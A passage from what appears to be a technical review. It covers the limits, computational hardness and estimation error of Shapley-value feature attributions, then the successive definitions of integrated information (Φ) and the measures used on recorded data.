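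*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a weakness that the interventional and conditional versions share. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is easy to interpret. But suppose the model multiplies two independent features with mean zero, and the input is (10, 0.1). Each feature gets a value of 0.5, although raising the second by one unit would add 10 to the output and raising the first by one unit would add only 0.1. A user therefore can't tell from the values which change to the input would have the largest effect.

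Sarpong and Commey call the question of which attribution is correct "usually ill-posed". That seems right in general, but many specific questions do have an answer. Interventional values suit someone who wants to know which inputs a model uses, provided they also check whether the filled-in examples are realistic. Conditional values suit someone who wants to know what they can infer about the output from a feature's value, including through other features. In practice, people may get one kind when they want the other. The SHAP paper defines conditional values, but its widely used algorithms typically compute interventional ones, according to *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025).

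### The objection from relevance

A more radical objection is that exact Shapley values can mislead even when the features are independent and the dispute above disappears. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) prove in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that a feature irrelevant to a prediction can score higher than a relevant one, and that a relevant feature can score zero.

Relevance here is defined in terms of logic. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing them at their current values guarantees that prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature from it breaks the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set.

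Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, give an example with two binary features. One version of it has these outputs:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four inputs are equally likely, and the one to explain is (1, 1). Fixing x₁ = 1 guarantees the output 1, so the only minimal sufficient set contains x₁ alone, and x₂ is irrelevant. The payoffs are 0.75 for the empty coalition, 1 for x₁, 1.25 for x₂ and 1 for both. Adding x₁ first raises the payoff by 0.25 and adding it second lowers it by 0.25, so its Shapley value is 0. Adding x₂ first raises the payoff by 0.5 and adding it second changes nothing, so its value is 0.25. A baseline of (0, 0) still gives the irrelevant x₂ more credit than x₁, with values of 1 and 0.5.

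*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) examines all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features to find out how common such cases are. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for at least one input. Each function has 16 inputs, though, and this happens in only about 10% of all pairs of a function and an input (105,184 pairs). An irrelevant feature outranks all the others in 1,664 pairs, or 0.16% of pairs.

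The sign of a Shapley value does not always distinguish relevant features from irrelevant ones. It does in one of their decision trees, where the irrelevant feature gets 0.17 and the three relevant ones get −0.12 each, but in 11.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one with the same sign. In 2024, Létoffé and colleagues constructed models with continuous outputs, including smooth ones, that have the same problem. This answers the objection that the earlier examples are artificial because they treat class labels as numbers. Defining relevance by the smallest sufficient sets instead of the minimal ones does not help either, because *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) proves that a feature that is irrelevant under the original definition remains irrelevant under this one.

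Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, quote a defence of the SHAP software that points to discoveries in leading journals and more than 34,000 citations of the SHAP paper. They respond that popularity can't establish rigour and that researchers should reassess the main conclusions of studies that relied on SHAP. A successful discovery shows that the scores were useful in that case, but scores can be useful without measuring relevance.

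The better reply is that Shapley values do not measure relevance in this sense. In the two-feature example, changing x₂ moves the output from −0.5 to 1.5 when x₁ is 0. The dummy axiom requires a zero score only for features that never affect the output, so the example violates none of the axioms. Relevance is also limited as a measure of importance because it ignores frequency, so a feature can be relevant because of a single, extremely rare combination of values. The objection still refutes a common reading of the scores, that a zero means the feature played no part in this prediction and a large score means it played a large part.

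Huang and Marques-Silva's group has since concluded that the value function is at fault. In *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025), they keep the Shapley formula but make a coalition worth 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 if it isn't. In the example above, x₁ then gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. Under this definition, a feature gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant. But a coalition that secures the prediction in 99.9% of cases is still worth 0, the same as an empty one.

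The 2026 paper compares the new scores with SHAP's on eleven datasets by measuring the overlap between their top five features on a scale from 0 to 1. It reports essentially no correlation, but the average overlap ranges from 0 on images of handwritten digits to 0.84 on a dataset of irises, which has only four features. Low overlap is also expected when two scores have different targets, so it isn't evidence that SHAP estimates its own target badly. For complex models, the new software checks sufficiency only on a sample of inputs, which changes the target again.

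### Which exact values are tractable

Enumerating all 2^d coalitions is slow, but a faster method might still exist. Complexity theorists study whether any algorithm can compute the values in polynomial time, where running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If a problem is NP-hard, or #P-hard (at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logical puzzle), a polynomial-time algorithm for it would prove P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

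Marzouk and colleagues show that the difficulty of computing Shapley values exactly depends on the value function as well as on the model. For decision trees, linear regression and ensembles of trees that predict a number, baseline and interventional values can be computed in polynomial time, whether the background data are a finite set of examples or follow a hidden Markov model, a much richer class of distributions. Conditional values for the same models are NP-hard to compute on a finite set of examples, but tractable if the features are independent. Someone who switches from conditional to interventional values to save time computes a different quantity, even though the computation is exact.

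Tractability also depends on what the model outputs. Shapley values are tractable for an ensemble that adds up its trees' scores because, by linearity, the ensemble's values are the sums of the trees' values. If the ensemble outputs only the class with the most votes, its output is no longer a sum, so linearity doesn't apply and even baseline values are NP-hard to compute.

The proof turns a logical puzzle into an ensemble of trees. The puzzle is to decide whether any assignment of some yes-or-no variables satisfies all m clauses, each a short condition on those variables. Each clause gets a small tree that votes 1 if the clause holds and an extra feature is also 1. Another m − 1 trees always vote 0, so the ensemble outputs 1 only if all m clause trees vote 1. With a baseline of all zeros and an input of all ones, each coalition corresponds to one assignment, and the extra feature contributes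 only to coalitions whose assignment solves the puzzle. Its Shapley value is positive exactly when a solution exists, so even deciding whether the value exceeds zero is as hard as solving the puzzle.

Marzouk and colleagues prove that even baseline values are hard to compute for neural networks. *Verified SHAP* (2026) therefore computes provable bounds on the exact values. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) proves that exact values are still tractable for binarized networks, whose weights and activations take only two values, if the width of the layers and the number of connections per neuron stay fixed as the network grows. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists exact algorithms that exploit the structure of several other kinds of model, including Gaussian processes and some graph neural networks.

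A different averaging rule can also make the computation easier. Asymmetric Shapley values average only over the orders in which causes come before their effects, so they give up the symmetry axiom. *Beyond Shapley* (2026) studies them for naive Bayes distributions, in which one variable influences all the others, which are otherwise independent. For these distributions, ordinary Shapley values with the conditional value function are #P-hard to compute even for trivial models. Asymmetric ones take polynomial time for decision trees, because the common cause comes first in every permitted order and the remaining features are independent once its value is known.

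The repaired value function based on sufficiency has no known polynomial-time algorithm, according to Létoffé and colleagues' 2026 paper. The same group's earlier proposal, in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025), is tractable for some families of classifiers.

These hardness results concern exact values in the worst case. Enumeration is still feasible for a network with ten inputs, and for larger networks the previous section's bound on sampling random orders still applies. That bound holds for any model whose output is a probability, as long as one can compute each coalition's payoff exactly. With a fixed baseline, each payoff takes one run of the model.

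## Estimating Shapley values: error and unstable rankings

The value function determines the Shapley values exactly, so estimators of them can differ only in numerical error. These estimators are designed to reduce the number of evaluations of the value function, since each evaluation takes at least one run of the model.

### Sampling orderings

Suppose a model has three features, A, B and C, and a coalition's payoff is 1 if it contains A and at least one of the others, and 0 otherwise. The exact Shapley values are 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C.

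The simplest estimator averages each feature's contribution over randomly drawn orderings. In the ordering B, A, C, feature A contributes 1 and the others contribute 0. The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over repeated runs equals the exact value. It is also consistent, meaning it converges to the exact value as the number of evaluations grows.

Each ordering of d features takes d + 1 evaluations but yields only one contribution per feature. Maximum sample reuse uses each evaluation to update every feature's estimate. It adds a coalition's payoff, suitably weighted, to the estimates of the features in the coalition and subtracts it from those of the absent features. This estimator is unbiased too, but Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, point out that its variance depends on the size of the payoffs,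 not on the differences between neighbouring coalitions. If every payoff rises by 100, no feature's contribution changes, but the estimates become much noisier because the additions and subtractions cancel only on average.

### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP, the best-known general-purpose estimator in the SHAP software, turns the problem into a regression. It looks for an additive model of the payoffs, in which feature i adds a fixed amount βᵢ whenever it is present:

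v(S) ≈ v(∅) + Σ_{i ∈ S} βᵢ

The amounts must add up to v(N) − v(∅), as efficiency requires. Each coalition between the empty and the full one gets the weight

w(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. With these weights, the best-fitting amounts over all coalitions are exactly the Shapley values.

In the example, all six intermediate coalitions have the same weight. B and C are interchangeable, so each gets b, which leaves 1 − 2b for A. The sum of squared errors, 1 − 4b + 12b², is smallest at b = 1/6, which gives A 2/3. The additive model fits badly, since it predicts 2/3 for A alone, where the payoff is 0. Its coefficients nevertheless equal the exact Shapley values.

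To avoid evaluating every coalition, Kernel SHAP samples some with probability proportional to w(S) and fits the model to those. The bad fit now matters, because the coefficients depend on which coalitions are sampled. If the payoffs were additive, a small sample would recover the exact values.

In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) proved that the method is consistent but could not prove that it is unbiased. They built a provably unbiased version and ran both 250 times on one prediction from census data. Nearly all the error of both versions was variance, and the original had much less of it. They recommend the original because its lower variance matters more than a guarantee of unbiasedness.

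In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) changed how Kernel SHAP chooses coalitions. With 20 features, Kernel SHAP draws coalitions of one feature about five times as often as coalitions of ten. Their version, Leverage SHAP, draws every size equally often, and its error was about half that of the implementation in the SHAP software. They also proved that the number of evaluations it needs to get close to the best additive fit, with a stated probability, grows only slightly faster than the number of features. This also limits the error of the Shapley values, though the limit is looser when the payoffs are far from additive.

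### Correcting a simple model

A richer model can fit the payoffs more closely. By linearity, the Shapley values of v are those of any other function g plus those of the difference v − g. Witter and colleagues use this in a method called Regression MSR:

1. Evaluate a sample of coalitions and fit a model g to their payoffs. A good choice is boosted trees, an ensemble of decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.
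2. Compute the Shapley values of g exactly, which is fast for trees.
3. Estimate the Shapley values of v − g by maximum sample reuse and add them.

If g fits v well, the differences between them are small, so the third step adds little noise. Without that step, the result is just the Shapley values of g, which may never converge to those of v.

However, trees fit the coalitions they were trained on too closely, so the differences on those coalitions are smaller than elsewhere and the correction is too weak. Cross-fitting fixes this by dividing the sample into ten parts, fitting the trees to nine, computing the correction on the tenth, and repeating this for each part. Witter and colleagues prove that the cross-fitted estimator is unbiased. Without cross-fitting, the estimator is consistent but biased, and with trees its error was typically 1.8 times as large.

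With 40 evaluations per feature, the cross-fitted method's average squared error across eight datasets was 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's, 6.5 times lower than Kernel SHAP's and 11 times lower than the error from sampling orderings. With very few evaluations, Kernel SHAP did better because the trees had too little data to learn from.

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, show that the leading error term has the same form for many of these estimators. It depends only on how the estimator draws coalitions and which simplified model of the payoffs it uses, explicitly or implicitly. That model is zero everywhere for maximum sample reuse, additive for Kernel SHAP and a set of trees for Regression MSR. In their own estimator, they choose both the sampling method and the model to minimize this term.

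In *ShaplEIG*, Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues (2026) choose each new coalition to evaluate based on the payoffs seen so far. This helps most when each evaluation requires retraining a model and only a few evaluations are feasible.

### OddSHAP

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, found that half of what these models try to fit is irrelevant. Any value function f is the sum of two parts:

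f_odd(S) = ½ [ f(S) − f(N∖S) ]

f_even(S) = ½ [ f(S) + f(N∖S) ]

The odd part changes sign when a coalition is replaced by its complement, and the even part stays the same. Only the odd part affects the Shapley values. To see why, consider a feature i and a coalition S without it, and let T be the set of remaining features. The complement of S is T ∪ {i}, and the complement of S ∪ {i} is T. If f is even, i's contribution to T is therefore minus its contribution to S. Reversing an ordering of the features swaps those before i with those after it, so the Shapley formula gives S and T the same weight and the two contributions cancel.

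Covert and Lee reduced the variance of Kernel SHAP by evaluating every sampled coalition together with its complement. Fumagalli and colleagues explain why this works by proving that such pairs split the regression into separate fits to the odd and even parts. The even part therefore no longer affects the coefficients, and an interaction between two features causes no error.

Interactions among three or more features still do. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds interactions to the regression directly, but 101 features already have 166,650 possible groups of three. OddSHAP keeps only the most important odd terms:

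1. It evaluates a sample of coalitions and their complements.
2. It fits boosted trees to the payoffs and uses them to find the strongest interactions among odd numbers of features.
3. It fits a new regression with one term per feature and one per selected interaction, using Kernel SHAP's weights and matching the payoffs of the empty and full coalitions exactly.
4. It computes the Shapley values of the fitted function.

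The term for a group T of features is +1 if a coalition contains an even number of T's members and −1 if it contains an odd number. The term is an odd function exactly when T has an odd number of members. If β_T is the term's coefficient, feature i's Shapley value is −2 times the sum of β_T/|T| over all fitted groups T of odd size that contain i.

By default, OddSHAP's regression has one term for every ten evaluations. With 101 features and 11,126 evaluations, it can include about 1,000 interactions. With fewer than ten evaluations per feature, OddSHAP skips the regression and returns the Shapley values of the trees. The estimator is consistent, but Fumagalli and colleagues don't claim that it is unbiased.

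They tested it on 30 predictions for each of eight value functions, with roughly 100 evaluations per feature. The table gives mean squared errors, which are comparable only within a row. FFD-RD assumes there are no interactions among five or more features.

| Value function (features) | Orderings | Leverage SHAP | Regression MSR | FFD-RD | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, text (14) | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
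| Estate (15) | 5.3 × 10⁻³ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| ViT16, images (16) | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Cancer (30) | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| IL60, synthetic (60) | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁶ | – | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| CG60, synthetic (60) | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ | – | 6.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
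| NHANES (79) | 3.5 × 10⁻³ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | – | 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Crime (101) | 2.7 | 0.75 | 0.56 | – | 0.13 |

Of all the methods compared, OddSHAP had the lowest error on four value functions and the second lowest on the other four. FFD-RD assumes that large groups of features don't interact. It was the best method on Cancer, but its error was 35 to 41 times that of OddSHAP on the two neural networks, DistilBERT and ViT16, because that assumption is wrong for them.

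With 10,000 evaluations, using about 1,000 interactions cut the error at least sixfold compared with Leverage SHAP, but using many more made the regression overfit. The running time grows with the cube of the number of evaluations unless the user limits the number of terms.

### Reference values from trees

Such a benchmark needs exact Shapley values. For the two neural networks, Fumagalli and colleagues computed them by evaluating every coalition, which is feasible with 14 or 16 features. The other six models are ensembles of decision trees, for which the TreeSHAP algorithm computes exact values without evaluating every coalition. Witter and colleagues also used trees for every dataset with 30 or more features.

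Most tests on large inputs therefore use tree models, whose structure suits estimators that also use trees. OddSHAP's error was 4 to 670 times lower than Leverage SHAP's on the six tree models, but only 1.7 to 2.7 times lower on the two neural networks. The neural networks also had fewer features than most of the tree models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Still, the larger improvements may not carry over to large neural networks.

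The reference values can also contain rounding errors. Efficiency fixes the sum of exact Shapley values, so any discrepancy in the sum reveals an error. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) used this test and found the standard algorithm unstable for trees more than 32 levels deep. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports that a faster variant, Linear TreeSHAP, also gets less stable as trees get deeper. A correct sum doesn't prove that the values are correct, because errors in different features can cancel. The test is useless for Kernel SHAP, which forces its estimates to have the right sum even when the individual estimates are wrong.

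### When two features swap ranks

Many users look only at which features rank highest, and a small error can change the ranking. Take two features with true Shapley values of 0.10 and 0.08. Suppose the estimate from a single ordering has a standard deviation of 0.2 for each feature, and the errors are independent. After n orderings, the estimated difference has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √(2/n).

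With 100 orderings, the standard error of the estimated difference is 0.028, which is more than the true difference of 0.02. The estimated difference is roughly normally distributed, so the two features come out in the wrong order in about 24% of runs. Reducing this to 5% takes about 540 orderings, and reducing it to 1% takes about 1,080. If the true difference were 0.01, both reductions would take four times as many orderings. Yet with 100 orderings, each feature's estimate is off by only 0.016 on average, which most people would consider accurate.

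The errors are independent if each feature has its own sample of coalitions. If both features' contributions come from the same orderings, the errors may be correlated. A correlation of 0.5 would lower the swap rate after 100 orderings to 16%, and a correlation of −0.5 would raise it to 28%. Negative correlations are common because the contributions in each ordering have a fixed sum, so overestimating one feature means underestimating others.

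In practice, nobody knows the true difference. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, estimate the required sample from the observed one:

n = (z / observed difference)² × (σ₁² + σ₂²)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations for a single sample, and z is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level. An observed difference of 0.02 in the example gives about 770. This is more than 540 because the test has to allow for the researcher choosing which feature to call larger after seeing the data. For neural networks trained on the German credit data, the test could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs.

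*Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles* (2026) compares sampled and exact Shapley values for the members of ensembles that decide by vote. The sampled values mostly recovered the exact ranking, but in a few cases their rank correlation with the exact values was below 0.3.

Sampling more orderings doesn't correct errors in the payoffs. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) uses a trained model to predict the payoffs. If every prediction is within ε of the true payoff, each Shapley value can still be off by up to 2ε, even with unlimited sampling. Two items whose true values differ by less than 4ε could therefore remain in the wrong order.

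### Running the same explainer again

Hwang and colleagues measured how often this kind of instability occurs in practice. They used four datasets and five types of model: decision trees, random forests, boosted trees, a plain neural network and FT-Transformer, a transformer adapted to tables. They estimated Shapley values with Kernel SHAP and a method based on orderings, using 100 background examples, a sample size common in SHAP's tutorials.

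They measured the effects of randomness in the explainer and in model training separately. For the explainer, they kept the trained model fixed and drew the background data with five random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. For training, they kept the explainer's settings fixed and trained the model with different seeds. Differences between trained models mattered more on the two small datasets, with some exceptions, and the explainer's randomness mattered more on the two large ones.

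The table shows results for FT-Transformer and Kernel SHAP with a fixed model and randomly drawn background data. Five runs per input give ten pairs of runs.

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Pairs with different top three | Pairs with different top feature | Inputs whose top feature varied across five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
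| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | – | – |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% | 67.7% |

On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, two runs disagreed about the most important feature in more than 40% of cases. Hwang and colleagues suggest that many of its features have small, similar values, which would make swaps likely for the same reason as in the calculation above. Increasing the background sample to 1,600 examples lowered the rate of changes in the top three features from 49% to 19%.

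Explanations of confident predictions were not always stable either. The loan applicant whose two explanations had no top feature in common had a predicted 94% probability of being a bad risk. That applicant was an extreme case, but for the median applicant in the German data, three features ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

To judge whether a disagreement was large, Hwang and colleagues compared it with random reference models. For the sizes of the attributions, they randomly distributed a total of 0.4 among the features twice and measured the Euclidean distance between the two results. For the rankings, they shuffled one ordering slightly in two different ways. They varied the settings of both models and used the lowest resulting distance as the threshold.

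The distances between attributions exceeded the distance threshold in 0% of comparisons, after rounding, for every dataset and model. On Give Me Some Credit, changes in the top three features exceeded the ranking threshold in 10% to 65% of comparisons, depending on the model and how the background examples were drawn. Part of this contrast comes from the thresholds. For ten features, the formula gives a distance threshold of about 0.125, nearly a third of the total attribution, whereas any change in the top three exceeds the ranking threshold. But the changes in the top feature in the table don't depend on a threshold, so they confirm that rankings can shift a great deal while the attributions barely change.

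Fixing the seed in the study did not fully control which coalitions Kernel SHAP sampled, so some of the explainer's variation may come from this sampling rather than from the background data. This matters most for German Credit, where the method evaluated at most 1,024 of 65,536 coalitions. Datasets with ten features or fewer have at most 1,024 coalitions, so the method evaluated all of them.

Hwang and colleagues also compared the sampled explanations with a reference that used all the training examples as background data. K-Means backgrounds make runs agree by changing the quantity being estimated, and their results often differed from this reference. On Give Me Some Credit, the average distance from the reference was 0.026 to 0.051 for K-Means backgrounds, depending on the model, and 0.006 to 0.010 for random backgrounds. For the decision tree, the top three features differed from the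 reference in 89% of comparisons with K-Means backgrounds and 6% with random backgrounds.

The decision tree is the most reliable case. For some neural networks, the sampled and reference runs produced different model outputs, so the background data alone may not explain the differences between the runs. The reference for German Credit is approximate because it used the same limited number of coalitions. The published comparisons with reference runs cover only Diabetes and Give Me Some Credit.

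Comparing runs with each other cannot reveal such a discrepancy, so researchers need to compare them with results computed from the full background data. On Give Me Some Credit, a single set of runs over the 9,000 test inputs took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, even with only 100 background examples. However, researchers can do the comparison on a small sample of inputs.

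## Integrated information and its substitutes

The definition of integrated information is less settled than that of the Shapley values of a given value function. Its proponents have redefined Φ with each version of their theory, and the current definition gives no value for many systems, including brains. Researchers who work with recordings therefore compute other measures, and one of these can rise while another falls when the same system changes.

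### What the theory wants to measure

Integrated information theory starts from experience and asks what a physical system would have to be like to account for it. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), the proponents' statement of the current version, attributes five essential properties to every experience. It turns each into a requirement, or postulate, on a system's cause–effect power, meaning its ability to make a difference and to be affected:

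- Intrinsicality: the system must have this power over itself.
- Information: its current state must specify a particular cause and a particular effect.
- Integration: it must specify them as a whole, in a way that separate parts could not.
- Exclusion: it must have definite borders, so if several candidate systems overlap, only one of them counts.
- Composition: subsets of its units must specify causes and effects of their own, which overlap and form a structure.

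Tegmark (2016) points out in *Improved Measures of Integrated Information* that few researchers dispute that a conscious system must be integrated. The controversial claim is that the right kind of integration is also sufficient for consciousness.

### Building Φ step by step

Take two units that are each on or off. At every step, each unit copies the other's previous state with probability 0.9 and switches to the opposite of that state with probability 0.1. The first unit is currently on and the second is off.

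The calculation begins with the probable causes of this state. It assumes that all previous states were equally likely and works backwards:

p_c(x₀ | x₁) = p(x₁ | x₀) / Σ_x p(x₁ | x)

Here x₁ is the current state, x₀ is a possible previous state, and the sum runs over all previous states. In the example, "first off, second on" gets a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The two states that differ from it in one unit get 0.09 each, and the remaining state gets 0.01.

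The next step is to cut the system into two parts and infer each part's past from its present state alone, treating input from the other part as random noise. Each unit in the example depends only on the other, so its present state gives no information about its own past. Multiplying the two parts' probabilities gives 0.25 for every previous state of the system. The distance between these probabilities and those for the uncut system measures the information lost in the cut.

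A two-unit system can be cut in only one way, but larger systems can be cut in many, and the cut that destroys the least information is called the minimum information partition. Tegmark gives an example with four units, in which units 1 and 3 swap states at every step, as do units 2 and 4. The system looks highly integrated if units 1 and 2 are separated from 3 and 4, because that cut severs every connection. But its integrated information is zero, because separating 1 and 3 from 2 and 4 severs none.

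Comparing cuts of different sizes requires a further choice. A cut that separates one unit from all the others can lose only as much information as that unit can share, so the search would tend to favour lopsided cuts. The 2008 version of the theory corrected for this by dividing each loss by

K = (r − 1) × min_k H(Mᵏ)

where r is the number of parts and H(Mᵏ) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of part k. It used the divided values to choose the cut and then reported the undivided loss. The number of cuts grows quickly. Eight units have 127 divisions into two parts and 4,139 into two or more.

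### From version 2.0 to version 4.0

Version 2.0 of integrated information theory, from 2008, considers only causes. It measures the distance between the distribution for the whole, p, and the distribution for the separated parts, q, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q). Version 3.0, from 2014, calculates the loss for both causes and effects and takes the smaller. It uses the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the probability moved times the distance it travels. Version 4.0 uses the intrinsic difference, the largest value of p log(p/q) for any single state.

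These formulas give 1.06 bits, 0.80 and 1.37 bits for the probabilities in the copying example. The intrinsic difference is larger than the Kullback–Leibler divergence because it leaves out the other three states, whose terms are negative. These figures show only the effect of the choice of distance. They are not the full Φ of versions 3.0 and 4.0, which takes more steps to calculate.

Version 3.0 repeats the analysis for every subset of units. A subset is a "concept" if its causes and effects do not reduce to those of its parts. Φ is the distance between the set of all the system's concepts and the set that remains after the minimum cut.

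Version 4.0 splits the result into two numbers. *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy* (2026) describes how the first, φ_s, comes about:

1. Find the past state and the future state about which the current state conveys the most intrinsic information.
2. For each way of cutting connections between parts, calculate how much of the information about the cause and about the effect the cut destroys, and take the smaller amount.
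3. Find the minimum information partition and report the loss across it.

Version 4.0 selects the system with the highest φ_s among overlapping candidates. It then calculates Φ for that system by adding up the integrated information of its "distinctions", the successors of concepts, and of the "relations" that describe how distinctions overlap. The selected system therefore has both a φ_s and a Φ, which can differ greatly.

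Even a small, fully specified system may not have a unique Φ in version 4.0. Different sets of units can tie as a subset's strongest cause or effect, and *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (2026) notes that Φ can depend on the choice among them. The paper takes the highest value over all permitted choices. Two exact programs that handle ties differently could therefore return different values of Φ without any numerical error.

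Two studies that report Φ may also have computed different quantities. The studies of simulated neurons and animal recordings in the first section, for example, used versions 3.0 and 4.0. *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* (Langer, van Oostrum and Ay, 2024) calculated both versions for simulated agents with two to four binary internal units. The two versions were correlated, but their values were on vastly different scales.

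### Three reasons why Φ can lack a value

The theory presents Φ as a fundamental physical quantity that doesn't depend on an observer's choices. It should therefore have a single value for any physical system. Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Φ measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, gave three reasons why version 3.0 doesn't meet this standard:

1. The earth mover's distance requires a distance between states. For units that are on or off, version 3.0 counts how many units differ, but units with more than two states allow several equally natural distances. Nor is the earth mover's distance the only way to compare probabilities.
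2. The calculation assumes that all previous states were equally likely. No such uniform distribution exists for a quantity without fixed limits, such as the voltage across a neuron's membrane.
3. Systems with memory, such as brains, lack the transition probabilities that the calculation needs.

The choice of distance noticeably changes the result even in the copying example. The result is 0.80 when distance is the number of differing units, 0.66 when it is the straight-line distance, and 0.56 when it is the largest difference in any single unit.

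A random walk illustrates the problem with memory. A counter goes up or down by one at each step with equal probability, and an observer records only whether it is above a threshold. If the counter is just above the threshold, it has a 50% chance of still being above it at the next step. If it is further up, it is certain to be. The observer can't tell from the recorded state which case applies. Averaging over all positions would require a uniform distribution over infinitely many integers, which doesn't exist.

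Integrated information theory prescribes a maximum over all possible ways of dividing a system into units, states and time steps, known as grainings. Barrett and Mediano argue that a single graining with memory is enough to leave this maximum undefined, so the observer cannot avoid the problem by choosing a better description.

Version 4.0 addresses the objection about distances by using the intrinsic difference, which depends only on probabilities and so needs no distance between states. In 2020, Leonardo Barbosa and colleagues, including Tononi, proved that it is the only measure with three properties they derive from the theory. This removes the arbitrariness for anyone who accepts those properties. In 2026, Barrett and Mediano, with five co-authors, repeated the other two objections but not this one.

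A defender can answer that the theory considers only discrete states, so a continuous quantity such as voltage would fall into one of a finite number of ranges, each counting as a state. Barrett and colleagues respond that nobody has shown that integrated information stays bounded as these ranges get finer. If it is unbounded, it still has no maximum over grainings.

Tegmark points out that if the next state depends on a finite number of earlier ones, redefining the present state to include them makes the system memoryless. This doesn't work for the above-or-below record of the random walk, which depends on an unlimited history. Using the counter's exact position instead would remove the memory, but the position has infinitely many possible values, so the problem of the uniform distribution returns.

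Johannes Kleiner and Sean Tull suggested in 2021 that the calculation could use entire future trajectories instead of only the next state. Barrett and colleagues reply that the calculation would still have to predict one part of a system without knowing the present state of another. Assigning probabilities to that state isn't enough if the prediction also depends on the other part's history.

A defender could also restrict the maximum to memoryless grainings. That seems the most promising repair, but the defender would need a reason for the restriction other than mathematical convenience. None of this affects small simulated systems with a finite number of states and no memory, for which Φ has a value once there is a rule for ties.

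### Six measures for recorded data

To measure integrated information from recordings, researchers usually replace the assumption that all previous states are equally likely with the frequencies in the data. Tegmark considers this more realistic for brains, because a uniform distribution would have typical neurons firing about half the time, which is more extreme than an epileptic seizure. But the resulting measure describes which previous states were actually likely, whereas the original describes which ones the mechanism could have come from (Mediano, Seth and Barrett, 2018, *Measuring Integrated Information*).

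Averaged over all current states, the 2008 measure can be written as a loss of information or as a gain in uncertainty. The two expressions are equal under a uniform distribution but generally differ when observed frequencies are used instead.

Let X_t be the state of the whole system at time t, Mᵏ_t the state of part k, and τ the time between two observations. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H(A | B) is the uncertainty about A that remains when B is known. For a given cut, whole-minus-sum integrated information is

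φ = I(X_{t−τ}; X_t) − Σ_k I(Mᵏ_{t−τ}; Mᵏ_t)

and stochastic interaction is

φ̃ = Σ_k H(Mᵏ_{t−τ} | Mᵏ_t) − H(X_{t−τ} | X_t)

The first measure is the information that the whole system's present state carries about its past state, minus the information that the parts carry about their own pasts. The second is the increase in uncertainty about the past when each part is considered separately.

Mediano and colleagues compared these two with four others:

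- Integrated synergy is the information about the system's future that the parts provide only in combination. It depends on how one defines the information that several parts share, and there is no agreed definition.
- Decoder-based integrated information is the loss suffered by someone who infers the past from the present with a model that ignores influences between the parts.
- Geometric integrated information is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the system and any system without connections between the parts. The parts of the disconnected system may still be correlated at a given moment.
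- Causal density is the average transfer entropy between pairs of parts, given the state of all the others.

### Two nodes with shared noise

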